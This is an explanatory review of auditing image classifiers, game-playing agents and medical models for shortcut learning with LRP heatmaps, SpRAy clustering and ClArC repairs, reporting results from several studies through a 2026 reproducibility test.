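An audit uses one explanation method to find out how a particular model works, whereas deletion and randomisation tests compare explanation methods. Researchers look for suspicious patterns in the model's heatmaps, then test their suspicions by editing the input. If the prediction changes as expected, this supports their hypothesis independently of the propagation rule used to produce the heatmaps.

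### Horses and the source tag

PASCAL VOC 2007 is a collection of 9,963 photographs showing 20 kinds of object, and for years it was a popular benchmark for image classifiers. Lapuschkin and colleagues audited two models on it. One was an SVM that used Fisher vectors, and the other was a convolutional network, trained first on ImageNet and then on the 2012 edition of PASCAL VOC. The table gives their average precision, which is 100% if a classifier ranks every photograph of the object above all the others:

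| Class | Fisher vector SVM | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| Horse | 80.45% | 81.60% |
| Boat | 70.88% | 77.20% |
| Aeroplane | 79.08% | 88.08% |
| Sheep | 49.58% | 74.04% |
| Average of all 20 classes | 59.99% | 72.12% |

The neural network and the SVM are almost equally good at finding horses, but their heatmaps look different. The network's relevance lies on the horse and its rider. In many photographs, most of the SVM's relevance lies in the lower left corner, on the source tag of a horse-picture website. About a fifth of the horse photographs have this tag, and the researchers who used the benchmark had not noticed it.

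Lapuschkin and colleagues confirmed the shortcut by editing photographs. When they removed the tag from a picture of a horse, the SVM no longer recognised the horse, and the relevance in the corner disappeared while the rest of the heatmap stayed the same. The network's prediction hardly changed. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the SVM classified it as a horse. More generally, the SVM recognised a considerably larger share of the horses in photographs with the tag than in those without it.

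SpRAy divided the SVM's heatmaps for "horse" into four groups. In one, the relevance lay on the horse and rider, and in another on wooden hurdles and other surroundings typical of show jumping. In the other two, it lay on the source tag, with portrait photographs in one group and landscape photographs in the other. Bach and colleagues had already found the tag by looking at individual heatmaps for their study of Fisher vectors, so the horse result shows only that SpRAy can recover a known shortcut.

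Heatmaps suggested a difference between the models that their scores did not show. Both models found horses more reliably in photographs with hurdles. They may have used the hurdle as a clue, or they may have recognized the distinctive tall, narrow outline of a horse seen from the front in mid-jump, which is common in these photographs. The network's heatmaps marked the horse and the rider's knees, while the SVM's marked the hurdle. This evidence comes from heatmaps rather than edited photographs, so the difference is less certain than the finding about the tag.

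### Boats and water

For the boat class, the SVM's relevance lay mostly on the water. Boats below the horizon often had negative relevance because they hid part of the water. A person standing in front of the water also had negative relevance, although people appear in almost a third of the boat photographs. The neural network's heatmaps followed the outlines of the boats.

SpRAy also flagged the class "boat". When Lapuschkin and colleagues ranked the classes by the second eigenvalue of the SVM's heatmaps, "horse" came first and "boat" second, with a noticeable gap before the third class. The heatmaps for "boat" formed one or two small groups only weakly connected to the rest.

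Results on a photograph of a shipwreck on land supported the finding. The image contributed strong evidence against "boat" in the SVM, which predicted "aeroplane", while the outline of the wreck still contributed positive evidence in the network. This is a weaker test than editing out a tag, because a wreck on land differs from an ordinary boat in more than the missing water. Lapuschkin and colleagues also report that removing the background made the SVM's predictions worse.

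The SVM may have learned to rely on shortcuts, such as water at the bottom of an image or a tag in one corner, partly because its training set was small and lacked variety. Its pipeline also computed a separate Fisher vector for each of eight areas (the whole image, three strips and four quarters), so the SVM could learn where in the image these clues appeared. The neural network had already been trained on a much larger image collection, which included several categories of animals that resemble horses.

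Models that rely on background clues do not always score well. For "sheep", the SVM did much worse than the network. Bach and colleagues found that the SVM relied on the texture of the wool and on the grass, while the network relied on the animal's outline. A large difference in scores can be a sign that one model has learned less useful features, but the differences for "horse" and "boat" were too small to show this.

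### Aeroplanes and padded borders

The network also used a shortcut, which researchers had missed when they looked through its heatmaps for all 20 classes. SpRAy then showed unusually large gaps between the smallest eigenvalues for "aeroplane", and a small group of heatmaps with relevance along the top and bottom edges of the image.

Preprocessing added these edges to the photographs. The network needs square images, so a program shrank each photograph until its longer side measured 256 pixels, filled the missing space by repeating the border pixels, and kept only the central 227 by 227 pixels. A 4 to 3 landscape photograph shrinks to 256 by 192 pixels and needs 32 extra rows at the top and 32 at the bottom. After the crop, about 35 of the 227 rows are padding. If the photograph shows an aeroplane in the sky, these rows are usually plain blue.

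Lapuschkin and colleagues suspected that the network had learned to treat plain borders as evidence for an aeroplane. They compared the usual padding with five other ways of making an image square: mirroring the photograph at its edges, cropping it, and padding it with sky blue, a random colour or random noise. For aeroplane photographs, all five lowered the average score for "aeroplane". Noise lowered it most, and sky blue lowered it less than cropping or a random colour did.

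The drop caused by noise is weak evidence on its own, because noisy borders could lower the score simply by being unlike anything in the training data. The test on roughly 4,700 photographs without an aeroplane is better evidence. Padding these with a suitable plain colour raised the score for "aeroplane", while mirroring, cropping and noise lowered it. General damage to the image would not explain the increase. Plain borders also had a larger effect at the top and bottom than at the sides, as expected from the heatmaps.

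The shortcut contributed to the predictions but did not dominate them. When the researchers padded the images with noise, the relevance at the borders disappeared, while the relevance on the aeroplane hardly changed. The ratio of average relevance outside the object's bounding box to average relevance inside it was low for this class, which correctly indicated that the network relied mainly on the aeroplane but did not reveal the shortcut.

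The padding tests also make the conclusion less dependent on the propagation rule. The researchers used the alpha-beta rule with α = 2 and β = 1 throughout the network, which can produce similar heatmaps for different classes. The heatmaps alone would therefore be weak evidence that the borders counted towards "aeroplane" in particular, but the change in that class's score shows that they did.

### Pinball without flippers

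Lapuschkin and colleagues also audited networks that had learned to play Atari video games by trial and error. These networks take the last four frames of the game, each reduced to 84 by 84 grey pixels, and estimate the future reward for each possible action. The program usually carries out the action with the highest estimate, and the heatmaps explain that estimate.

In *Video Pinball*, the network outscored human players. Its heatmaps never showed relevance on the flippers. At first, the relevance lay on the ball and on a pipe at the top right. It then spread to the icons at the bottom of the screen that count how often the ball has passed through the pipe. After the fourth pass, the relevance moved to another pipe at the top left.

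Recordings of the game showed that the network controlled the ball entirely by nudging the table. It sent the ball through the right pipe four times, which earned an extra ball, and then bounced it back and forth through the left pipe to collect points. It kept its nudging just below the level that triggers the game's penalty for tilting the table. On a real pinball machine, a few strong nudges would probably have ended the turn.

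The recordings confirm that the network did not use the flippers, but they do not show whether it ignored them in the image. Erasing the flippers from the frames and checking whether the network still chose the same actions would test this. Lapuschkin and colleagues argue that the heatmaps reveal the strategy after a single game, while an observer without them would have to watch many more. This seems plausible, although they did not compare human observers with and without heatmaps.

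### How relevance changed during training

In *Breakout*, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. A good strategy is to dig a tunnel at the side of the wall, so that the ball gets behind it and destroys many bricks without further help. Lapuschkin and colleagues studied how networks learn this strategy. They trained six networks and saved each one 200 times, which gave 1,200 snapshots. They then computed heatmaps for the same frames with every snapshot and measured the relative relevance of the ball, the paddle and the tunnel:

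r = (relevance on the object / relevance in the frame) · (area of the frame / area of the object)

A ball that covers 0.5% of the frame and gets 5% of the relevance has r = 10. Without dividing by the total relevance, every object would seem more relevant in better networks, because they predict higher rewards.

The ball became relevant first, before the networks could play well, and the paddle followed a few training stages later. The tunnel's relevance began to rise after about 40 to 50 of the 200 stages and levelled off around stage 80. The networks also began to dig tunnels after about 40 stages, so the heatmaps changed at about the same time as the networks' play.

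A network with fewer convolutional layers took about five stages longer to focus on the ball and paddle, but later gave the tunnel even more relevance. Another, with one fully connected layer instead of two, learned to follow the ball very early, but it returned only three out of four balls, and the tunnel never became important in its heatmaps. Relevance and playing style therefore changed together across designs as well as over time. This is better evidence than a single heatmap, but it is still a correlation, because the researchers did not alter the tunnel in the input.

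The result for the tunnel also depends on the propagation rules. A tunnel consists of black pixels, which get relevance only because the researchers used the w-squared rule in the lowest layer. Sensitivity heatmaps of the same networks gave the tunnel no weight and marked the area around the ball more strongly than the ball itself.

The audit also uncovered a failure that is hidden in normal play, where the program chooses one action in ten at random. When the researchers switched off the random actions, a fully trained network that lost the ball late in the game kept choosing to move right and never launched a new one. The paddle was already at the edge, so the image stopped changing and the game was stuck. Relevance on the paddle had peaked about ten time steps before this point and then fell to almost nothing. In normal play, a random action eventually restarts the game.

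### What clustering recovered from the games

To apply SpRAy, Lapuschkin and colleagues recorded about 95 seconds of each game. For *Breakout*, they clustered the heatmaps from 931 time points. The largest cluster covered the early phase, when the wall was mostly intact, and another covered the end, when the ball was behind the wall.

The 941 time points from *Video Pinball* formed three main clusters. One covered the attempts to get the ball through the right pipe, which took about 30% of the time. The other two covered the attempts at the left pipe, which together took about half of the time, one for when the ball was high and one for when it was low. SpRAy split this single strategy into two clusters because the relevance was in different places, as it did with the source tag in portrait and landscape photographs.

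Some grouping by time is expected, since successive heatmaps resemble each other under almost any explanation method. The researchers also already knew the phases from watching the games. The clusters are a useful summary of a long recording, but they are therefore weaker evidence than the aeroplane result, where SpRAy helped find something that inspection had missed.

### Brain scans and skull-stripping

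Before training a network to detect Alzheimer's disease in MRI scans, researchers often use software to remove the skull and everything else outside the brain. This step, called skull-stripping, usually improves accuracy. A 2025 audit, *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification*, examined what the networks learn from it.

The study used 990 scans from 159 patients and 990 scans from 201 healthy people of similar age and sex. All of a person's scans went into the same part of the data, so a network could not succeed by recognising people it had seen in training. On skull-stripped scans, most of the relevance in the average heatmap was along the edge of the brain. This suggested that the networks relied on the brain's size and shape rather than the texture of the tissue, which also changes in Alzheimer's disease.

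To test this, the researchers removed the texture by turning every point of the scan either black or white, depending on whether it was brighter than a threshold. They trained new networks on these scans using three different thresholds, and later tested all the networks on 759 scans from Austria. The table gives the average accuracy:

| Brightness threshold | Full scans | Skull-stripped scans | Full scans, Austrian data | Skull-stripped scans, Austrian data |
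|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (normal scan) | 71.1% | 81.6% | 72.3% | 72.9% |
| 13.75% | about 62.5% | 78.1% | 52.5% | 58.5% |
| 27.5% | 72.7% | 79.6% | 51.9% | 52.2% |
| 41.25% | 78.0% | 81.6% | 69.5% | about 68% |

With skull-stripping, networks trained on black-and-white scans were almost as accurate as those trained on normal ones, so size and shape are enough to reach nearly the same accuracy. But this does not prove that the original networks relied on size and shape, because the black-and-white results come from networks trained on the altered scans. The ROAR deletion test has the same weakness.

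Heatmaps from the black-and-white, skull-stripped scans had correlations of 0.51 to 0.58 with those from normal skull-stripped scans. For full scans, the correlations were only 0.08 to 0.23. Part of this difference may be an artifact of the propagation rule. The study used the alpha-beta rule with α = 1 and β = 0, which gives no relevance to inputs with the value zero. If that rule also applied to the lowest layer, everything outside the brain had zero relevance in all the heatmaps from skull-stripped scans, which would make them more alike. The areas of highest relevance overlapped by only 15% to 17%.

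The Austrian data provide the strongest evidence of a problem. Skull-stripping improved accuracy by more than ten percentage points on the original data but by less than one point on the Austrian scans. The researchers found that skull-stripping had shifted the measured brain volumes in the Austrian data relative to the original data, which may explain much of this gap. However, the Austrian patients and healthy people came from two separate studies, so other differences between the groups may also have affected the results.

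It is debatable whether this is a Clever Hans effect. Alzheimer's disease shrinks the brain, so brain volume is a legitimate sign of the disease, unlike a source tag on a photograph of a horse. But the networks still depended on a measurement that the software can change, so developers should test a network with different preparation steps before using it in a hospital.

SpRAy had a smaller role in this audit. Only the network trained on full scans with the highest threshold had heatmaps whose clusters matched the division into patients and healthy people. One of its clusters also showed relevance in the skull, where signs of Alzheimer's disease would not be expected. The healthy people whom the standard network mistook for patients formed two clusters, one with more relevance in the temporal lobes and one with more pronounced ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces inside the brain. These clusters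 suggest possible causes of the errors, but the study did not confirm them by editing scans.

### Foundation models trained without labels

A shortcut can do more damage in a foundation model, because developers build many other models on it. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024), Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues audited several image models trained without class labels. BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute that includes several of the researchers, later announced the study's publication in *Nature Machine Intelligence*.

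These models have no class score to explain. They turn each image into a list of numbers, its representation, and images with similar representations count as similar. The researchers therefore used BiLRP, an extension of LRP that explains the similarity of two images. It computes an LRP heatmap for each number in both representations and combines them:

BiLRP(x, x′) = Σₖ LRP(Φₖ(x)) ⊗ LRP(Φₖ(x′))

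Here Φₖ(x) is the k-th number in the representation of image x, and ⊗ multiplies every score from one heatmap by every score from the other. The result assigns a share of the similarity to each pair of regions.

Suppose that two X-rays each have two regions, a text label and the lungs. The representations are (4, 1) and (2, 1), so the similarity is 4 · 2 + 1 · 1 = 9. The heatmaps of the individual numbers are:

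| | First number: text | First number: lungs | Second number: text | Second number: lungs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First X-ray | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Second X-ray | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The two text labels together contribute 3 · 2 + 0 · 0 = 6, and the two pairs of lungs contribute 1 · 0 + 1 · 1 = 1. The remaining 2 comes from the lungs in the first X-ray combined with the text in the second. The model's prediction that the images are similar would be correct, but it would be based mainly on both having a label.

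Kauffmann and colleagues found this pattern in PubMedCLIP, a model trained on medical images and their captions. In the pairs of COVID-19 X-rays they show, much of the similarity came from text printed on the images. They also trained a classifier on PubMedCLIP's representations to detect COVID-19, using X-rays from two sources. Its accuracy, averaged over the two classes, was 88.6%. All the positive cases came from one source, a public collection on GitHub. Within that collection, accuracy was only 75.2%, and the classifier wrongly reported COVID-19 in 40% of the negative cases. This drop is consistent with the heatmaps but does not prove that text was the cause, because the two sources also differ in other ways.

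The tests on ordinary photographs were more specific. The researchers trained classifiers for eight kinds of truck and 16 kinds of fish on the representations of three general models. CLIP had learned to match images with captions. SimCLR and Barlow Twins had learned to recognise differently cropped and coloured versions of the same image. BiLRP suggested that CLIP relied on a logo in the corner of pictures of garbage trucks, while SimCLR and Barlow Twins relied on the truck itself. For fish, all three models appeared to rely on the people in the pictures. The table gives the accuracy on the original test images and on images chosen or edited so that the suspected clue no longer helped:

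| Model | Trucks | Trucks, logo added to every image | Fish | Fish, only images with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% | 86.5% | 83.8% |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% | 82.2% | 78.6% |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2% | 80.2% | 83.1% | 75.6% |
| Model trained with labels | 83.8% | 83.2% | 86.2% | 84.2% |

The truck result agrees closely with the heatmaps. Adding a logo to every image lowered CLIP's accuracy by 4.5 percentage points but made almost no difference to the other models. After the researchers removed the parts of CLIP that responded most strongly to text, its accuracy was 85.0% even with the logo.

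The fish result is less clear because CLIP lost only slightly more than the model trained with labels (2.7 points against 2.0), and because the researchers tested on a different selection of photographs instead of editing people out of the same ones. The larger drops for SimCLR and Barlow Twins still support their explanation that cropping favours people in the centre of an image, since a model can often match two crops of the same photograph by the person in them.

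### Defects and fine detail

The same study audited anomaly detectors that look for manufacturing defects. They learn from pictures of intact products and raise an alarm if a new picture is too different. One of them, D2Neighbors, compares the pixels of a new picture with those of its nearest neighbours in the training data. Its F1 score averaged 0.92 across five product categories. This score combines the share of defects found with the share of alarms that are correct, and its maximum is 1.

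The heatmaps correctly marked the defects but also showed some relevance in the background. To find out why, Kauffmann and colleagues added a step that converts the image into frequencies, which range from coarse patterns to fine detail, and back again. The step does not change the prediction, but it lets LRP divide the relevance among frequencies as well as pixels. Most of the background relevance came from very fine detail.

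This suggested that the detector would fail if the fine detail changed. The researchers tested this by shrinking the images with a better method, which smooths out such detail. D2Neighbors' F1 score fell from 0.92 to 0.80, and the share of defects it missed rose from 4% to 26%, although the images had improved. The score of PatchCore, a more advanced detector, fell from 0.92 to 0.85. Blurring the images before they reached the detectors prevented nearly all the loss. The test is convincing because the researchers used the heatmaps to predict which harmless change would cause trouble, and the blur removed the suspected cause.

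*The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) compared heatmaps with pixel-by-pixel markings of the real defects. Every detector it tested was sometimes right for the wrong reason, and the wrong reasons differed between detectors. Combining several detectors reduced the problem.

### The shortcuts that audits miss

Researchers cannot tell from any of these audits what share of the model's shortcuts it found. They can test a suspicious pattern by editing the input, but they cannot do this for patterns they missed. Audits that find a surprising shortcut are probably also more likely to be published, because they make better papers than audits that find nothing.

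Some steps of an audit missed problems that other steps of the same audit caught. People who looked through the network's heatmaps for all 20 PASCAL VOC classes missed the padded borders. The SVM used empty sky in the upper half of an image as evidence for "aeroplane". This shortcut was barely detectable from the eigenvalues, but it was visible in individual heatmaps and, on closer inspection, in the two-dimensional map of heatmaps.

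Shortcuts without a clear position are especially easy to miss. The source tag produced a bright spot in one corner of the heatmap, but the fine detail in the product pictures was spread over the whole background and could be mistaken for noise. Kauffmann and colleagues identified it only after they added a step to separate frequencies. A model's reliance on overall brightness or on a scanner's characteristics could be hard to detect for the same reason, and an analyst would need to suspect the property before choosing a way to display it.

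The audits also provide little evidence about whether LRP was necessary. Lapuschkin and colleagues compared it with sensitivity heatmaps for *Breakout*, but a simpler method might also have found the source tag in the horse photographs. For example, covering one part of each photograph at a time should have revealed that the lower left corner affected the SVM's predictions. To compare how many shortcuts different methods miss, researchers need models whose shortcuts they already know.

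## Evidence from planted shortcuts, repaired models and human readers

Researchers who plant a shortcut in the training data know which images contain it, so they can count a method's misses and false alarms. This makes planted shortcuts a stricter test than an audit. The researchers also have to check that the model learned the shortcut, because it is not an error if the method fails to detect a feature the model doesn't use.

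### Coloured digits

Anders and colleagues planted colour shortcuts in MNIST, a collection of white handwritten digits on a black background. They made ten versions of the dataset, one for each digit. For each version, they coloured 20% of the images of that digit, left the rest white, and trained a small convolutional network. They then coloured every validation image to check whether the network had learned the shortcut. A network that relies on the colour mistakes other digits for the one that was coloured in training.

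For the digits 0, 3, 6, 7 and 9, accuracy fell from about 98% to below 30%, and SpRAy clearly separated the coloured images from the white ones. The networks for 2 and 4 had barely learned the shortcut, and SpRAy correctly did not flag them. However, it missed the shortcut for 8, where the separability score τ was close to zero even though the network often mistook coloured digits for an 8. For 1, τ was high although the colour caused comparatively few errors.

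SpRAy therefore found most but not all of the shortcuts. The test was easy because a colour that occurs in only one class is a very simple shortcut, and because the researchers set the number of clusters to two, when an analyst would not normally know the right number.

Another experiment suggests why examining a network's activations may not be enough. Anders and colleagues put a small grey square on a quarter of the aeroplane pictures in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. They then searched for the marked pictures with Spectral Signature, which looks for outliers among the hidden activations, but it did hardly better than chance, with an AUC just above 0.5. The same method worked perfectly on a backdoor, for which the researchers put the square on pictures of other classes and relabelled them as aeroplanes. A marked aeroplane still looks like an aeroplane, so its activations do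 not stand out. This supports clustering relevance instead, but the experiment did not compare the two approaches directly, because SpRAy was tested on the digits.

### Artefacts in ImageNet

Nobody has a complete list of the shortcuts in ImageNet, so Anders and colleagues checked how well τ ranks its 1,000 classes by inspecting 103 of them by hand: the 20 with the highest scores, the 20 with the lowest and 63 random ones. Within the top 20, a higher τ was a strong sign of a suspicious artefact, but in the other two groups the ranking was no better than chance. The reference labels were the researchers' judgements about the images, not measurements of what the network used.

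The clusters revealed a watermark on pictures of garbage trucks, mannequin heads in the class "stole" (a kind of shawl), Chinese characters across pictures of cartons, and a puzzle-piece pattern printed over pictures of jigsaw puzzles. A small watermark in the bottom right corner of the carton pictures also appeared in many other classes.

To test whether these artefacts mattered, the researchers added each one to every validation image from 100 classes. Accuracy collapsed with the puzzle pattern but changed little with the garbage-truck watermark, even though the network's heatmaps had marked the watermark and SpRAy had isolated it in a distinct cluster. A distinct cluster is therefore a reason to test a feature, but it doesn't show how much that feature affects the predictions.

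### How class artifact compensation works

After finding an artefact, a developer can try to make the model ignore it. Anders and colleagues developed two methods for this, together called class artifact compensation (ClArC). Both require labels showing which images contain the artefact, and SpRAy's clusters can provide them.

Augmentative ClArC (A-ClArC) continues the model's training:

1. Isolate the artefact, for example by cutting a watermark out of an affected image.
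2. Add it to randomly chosen images of all classes, so that it no longer points to one class.
3. Train the model further on these images, so that it learns to rely on other features.

Projective ClArC (P-ClArC) needs no further training of the model:

1. Choose a layer and collect its activations for images of the affected class, with and without the artefact.
2. Train a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart. Its weight vector v, scaled to length 1, is the direction in which the artefact shifts the activations. Such a direction is called a concept activation vector.
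3. Calculate z, the average activation of the images without the artefact.
4. Insert a new layer that replaces each activation vector a with

h(a) = a − v(vᵀa − vᵀz)

The new layer resets the component of a along v to its value at z and leaves everything else unchanged. Suppose a layer has two neurons, one for a laptop and one for a watermark, and that v = (0, 1) and z = (3, 1). The new layer then changes an image's activations from (3, 5) to (3, 1), which removes the watermark signal without affecting the laptop signal.

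The method depends on finding the right direction. If the classifier instead produced v = (0.6, 0.8), the result would be (1.08, 2.44). The repair would then remove almost two thirds of the evidence for the laptop and leave part of the watermark.

Some artefacts, such as mannequin heads, look different in every picture, so a program cannot simply paste them into other images. For these, A-ClArC can instead shift activations along v in a hidden layer.

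### Accuracy before and after the repair

In the coloured-digit experiment, all the networks classified about 99% of the ordinary test images correctly, before and after repair with A-ClArC. When every test image was coloured, the accuracy of some unrepaired networks fell to 10%, while the repaired ones did nearly as well as on ordinary images. P-ClArC also improved accuracy on coloured images, but by less. Replacing v with a random direction made accuracy much worse, which suggests that v captured the colour.

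A-ClArC had mixed results on ImageNet. With the puzzle pattern on every image, it brought accuracy back to about 50%. It clearly helped with the Chinese characters, helped slightly with the mannequin heads, and made little difference for the garbage-truck watermark, which had hardly affected the network. Accuracy on ordinary images was not visibly lower than for a network that had the same amount of extra training without added artefacts.

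Anders and colleagues also applied P-ClArC to a network that classified skin lesions with 82% accuracy. In its training data, colourful plasters appeared only next to harmless moles, so the network could learn to treat a plaster as a sign of a harmless lesion. Shifting the activations in layer 4 along v lowered the average probability of the correct class from 0.97 to 0.30, and P-ClArC raised it to 0.96. This test is partly circular, because the same vector v creates the fault and removes it. The researchers therefore used LRP heatmaps to check what v represented. In layer 4 it responded to the moles as well as the plasters, while in layer 10 it picked out the plasters much more precisely.

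Repairing a model can lower its accuracy. A network that classified faces as male or female was 94% accurate but used shirt collars as evidence for "male". P-ClArC in layer 10 corrected 8.4% of the errors on men and 3.1% of those on women, but it also turned 0.4% of the correct predictions on men and 0.9% of those on women into errors. Overall accuracy fell because the network had made far more correct predictions than errors.

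A successful repair can still lower the score, because the test images contain the same shortcut and the model loses some right answers without it. But this repair was also imprecise. The researchers had calculated v from pictures of men only, and in pictures of women the repair sometimes treated long hair or a pearl necklace as a collar.

### The 2026 reproducibility study: finding the shortcuts

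In April 2026, Delzer and Bender tested SpRAy and five repair methods with very little data, as is common in medicine. They used five datasets:

| Dataset | Task | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Squares | Dark or bright square | Brightness of the background |
| Smiling | Smiling or not | Opacity of a watermark |
| Blond | Blond or not | Gender |
| Camelyon17 | Healthy tissue or breast cancer | Colour cast of the hospital's images |
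| Follicles | Maturity of ovarian follicles | Size of the follicle |

The researchers made two versions of each of the first four datasets, with 1,000 images per version. In the symmetric version, the shortcut pointed to the correct class in 98% of the images, which left ten exceptions in each class. In the asymmetric version, one class had ten exceptions and the shortcut was evenly distributed in the other. Eight of every ten exceptions were in the training data and two in the validation data. The follicle images had a natural shortcut, which the researchers left unchanged.

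Delzer and Bender trained a ResNet-18 on each version and used SpRAy to find the exceptions, with concept relevance propagation instead of plain LRP. They report the size and accuracy of each group that SpRAy produced, which is enough to calculate how many exceptions it found:

| Version | Exceptions found | Other images wrongly included |
|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 19 of 20 | 2 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 9 of 10 | 0 |
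| Smiling, symmetric | 13 of 20 | 29 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | No usable result | – |
| Blond, both versions | No usable result | – |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 8 of 10 in one class, no usable result in the other | 3 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 9 of 10 | 2 |
| Follicles | 162 of 239 | 75 |

SpRAy was reliable only for Squares, the simplest dataset. In the asymmetric version of Camelyon17, it found most of the exceptions but mislabelled about a third of the images in the other class. It did poorly on the watermark, despite its earlier success with the source tag on horse photographs. The tag was either present or absent, while the watermark appeared in every image and varied only in opacity.

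In some of the cases counted as failures, SpRAy may have found other shortcuts. In Camelyon17, it grouped images by a black bar that happened to occur only in healthy tissue, and in Blond it grouped them by background colour. The networks may have used these features too, but there were no labels to check this.

The amount of manual work is a bigger problem for SpRAy. Automatic clustering almost never produced usable labels, so Delzer and Bender drew the cluster boundaries by hand on two-dimensional maps. They also tried many settings, and the choice of layer mattered most. For Squares, an intermediate layer gave clearer clusters than the second-to-last one, while most of the other datasets needed a late layer. The clarity of the heatmaps did not predict the quality of the clusters, since clear heatmaps of faces led to poor clusters and unclear heatmaps of squares led to good ones. Delzer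 and Bender knew which shortcut they were looking for, and they doubt that someone who didn't could reproduce their results.

### The 2026 reproducibility study: repairing the models

The five repair methods differ in what they change and in what they need:

| Method | How it repairs the model | Labels | Tuning and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep feature reweighting (DFR) | Retrains the last layer on equally many images from each group | Group labels for a balanced set | Almost no tuning, a few passes through the data |
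| Group DRO | Trains the whole network with extra weight on the groups it handles worst | Group labels for all images | Little tuning, several hundred passes |
| P-ClArC | Removes the shortcut's direction, here followed by further training | Shortcut labels for some images | Search for the best layer, at most 25 passes |
| RR-ClArC | Penalises sensitivity to the shortcut's direction during further training | Shortcut labels for some images | Extensive search, sometimes over 200 passes |
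| Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) | Adds altered images that fooled the model | None, but a teacher must judge the altered images | Mostly default settings, the most computation |

Images with the same class and shortcut value form a group, so each dataset has four groups. CFKD alters an image until the model changes its prediction. If the teacher finds that the true class has not changed, CFKD adds the altered image to the training data with its original label.

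The next table gives the average accuracy over the four groups, in per cent. The main figures are for true labels, and those in brackets are for labels from SpRAy, where it produced usable ones.

| Version | Before | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 94.5 | 79.6 (86.8) | 78.6 (76.1) | 61.3 (64.2) | 52.1 (52.1) |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 91.5 | 92.4 (90.4) | 85.2 (76.2) | 77.1 (76.8) | 73.9 (68.8) |
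| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | 79.6 | 68.7 (57.0) | 65.9 (64.6) | 56.3 (59.6) | 57.5 (54.0) |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 | 86.6 | 80.5 | 65.6 | 64.0 | 58.2 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 | 79.1 | 74.5 | 74.4 | 73.0 | 73.1 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 | 87.2 | 78.6 | 77.1 | 77.2 | 76.9 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 | 78.7 | 81.3 | 72.1 | 72.6 | 63.2 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 | 75.4 | 75.1 (75.8) | 81.5 (76.5) | 81.0 (77.0) | 81.8 (77.5) |
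| Follicles | 72.5 | 83.9 | 79.8 (68.8) | 76.6 (78.3) | 79.2 (73.5) | 82.7 (76.1) |

CFKD did best on six of the nine versions, and P-ClArC improved on the original model in all nine. In the symmetric version of Squares, CFKD raised the model's accuracy on its worst group from 1.8% to 88.3%. But in the asymmetric version of Camelyon17, it lowered accuracy on the worst group from 42.1% to 36.2%, and the researchers could not determine why.

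CFKD had an important advantage in the comparison because its teacher was a network trained on balanced data, which the other methods did not have. Bender is also one of CFKD's developers. DFR's inventors recommend using new images, but here it had to reuse training images, most of which the model already classified perfectly.

Only the figures in brackets are evidence about LRP, because the repairs with true labels did not need heatmaps. SpRAy's labels gave a lower accuracy than the true labels in 14 of 20 comparisons. For Follicles, RR-ClArC with SpRAy's labels made the model worse than before the repair. Still, most repairs with SpRAy's labels improved the model, so imperfect labels can be useful.

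In five of the 20 comparisons, SpRAy's labels gave a higher accuracy than the true labels, probably by chance. The researchers chose each method's settings by its accuracy on the validation data, where most of the rare groups had only two images. For the symmetric version of Smiling, this selected an RR-ClArC model with an accuracy of 57.0%, although the search with SpRAy's labels had also produced a model about as good as the best one with true labels. Someone with so little data could easily choose a poor model in the same way, even after finding the right shortcut.

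### When nobody knows what to look for

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied whether explanations can reveal a shortcut that the user does not suspect. They planted a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs. They called a model faulty if adding the shortcut to other images made it predict the class paired with that shortcut in more than 85% of cases, and normal if it did so in fewer than 10% of cases for every shortcut.

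They tested six methods, but not LRP. Four produce heatmaps: the gradient, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image), integrated gradients and guided backpropagation. The other two are TCAV, which measures a model's sensitivity to concepts chosen by the user, and influence functions, which rank the training images by their effect on a prediction.

When the tag was present, the heatmaps of faulty models marked it fairly well. For the hand X-rays, their structural similarity to an ideal heatmap that marked only the tag was between 0.65 and 0.81. Heatmaps from normal models also marked the tag, with similarities of 0.46 to 0.61, even though these models did not rely on it. None of the four methods reliably revealed the blur. On images without the planted tag or stripes, the heatmaps did not clearly show that a model was faulty.

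These figures do not apply directly to LRP, but some of the problems probably do. A blurred background has no distinct position, so it would be hard to recognise in any heatmap. False alarms are also plausible, since several propagation rules can give relevance to an input that has no effect on the output. LRP also cannot mark a tag in an image that does not contain one.

SpRAy partly avoids this last problem because it analyses the whole training set, including the affected images, so the result is stronger evidence against inspecting a few heatmaps than against clustering thousands. The study also measured structural similarity, a score that noise in a method's heatmaps can raise or lower.

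The subtitle of *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more positive, stating that some explanations "may be effective" for finding unknown shortcuts. The paper proposes a way to compare all types of explanation, which could include LRP, on this task.

All these tests assume an honest model, but people can also alter heatmaps on purpose without changing the model's predictions.

### What people learn from heatmaps

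Even a faithful heatmap is useful only if people draw the right conclusions from it. Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) tested this for LRP in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*. They asked 64 participants to predict whether a VGG-16 network would recognise a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. For each photograph, participants saw 12 similar examples with the network's results, including correct detections, missed objects and false alarms. Half of the participants also saw LRP heatmaps of the examples. Everyone received a bonus for correct answers.

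Participants with heatmaps answered correctly in 60.7% of cases, compared with 55.1% for those without (p = 0.045) and 50% expected from guessing. The heatmaps therefore added less than one correct answer in 14. They helped people notice specific features that the network responded to, but knowing these features did little to help people predict its behaviour on a new image.

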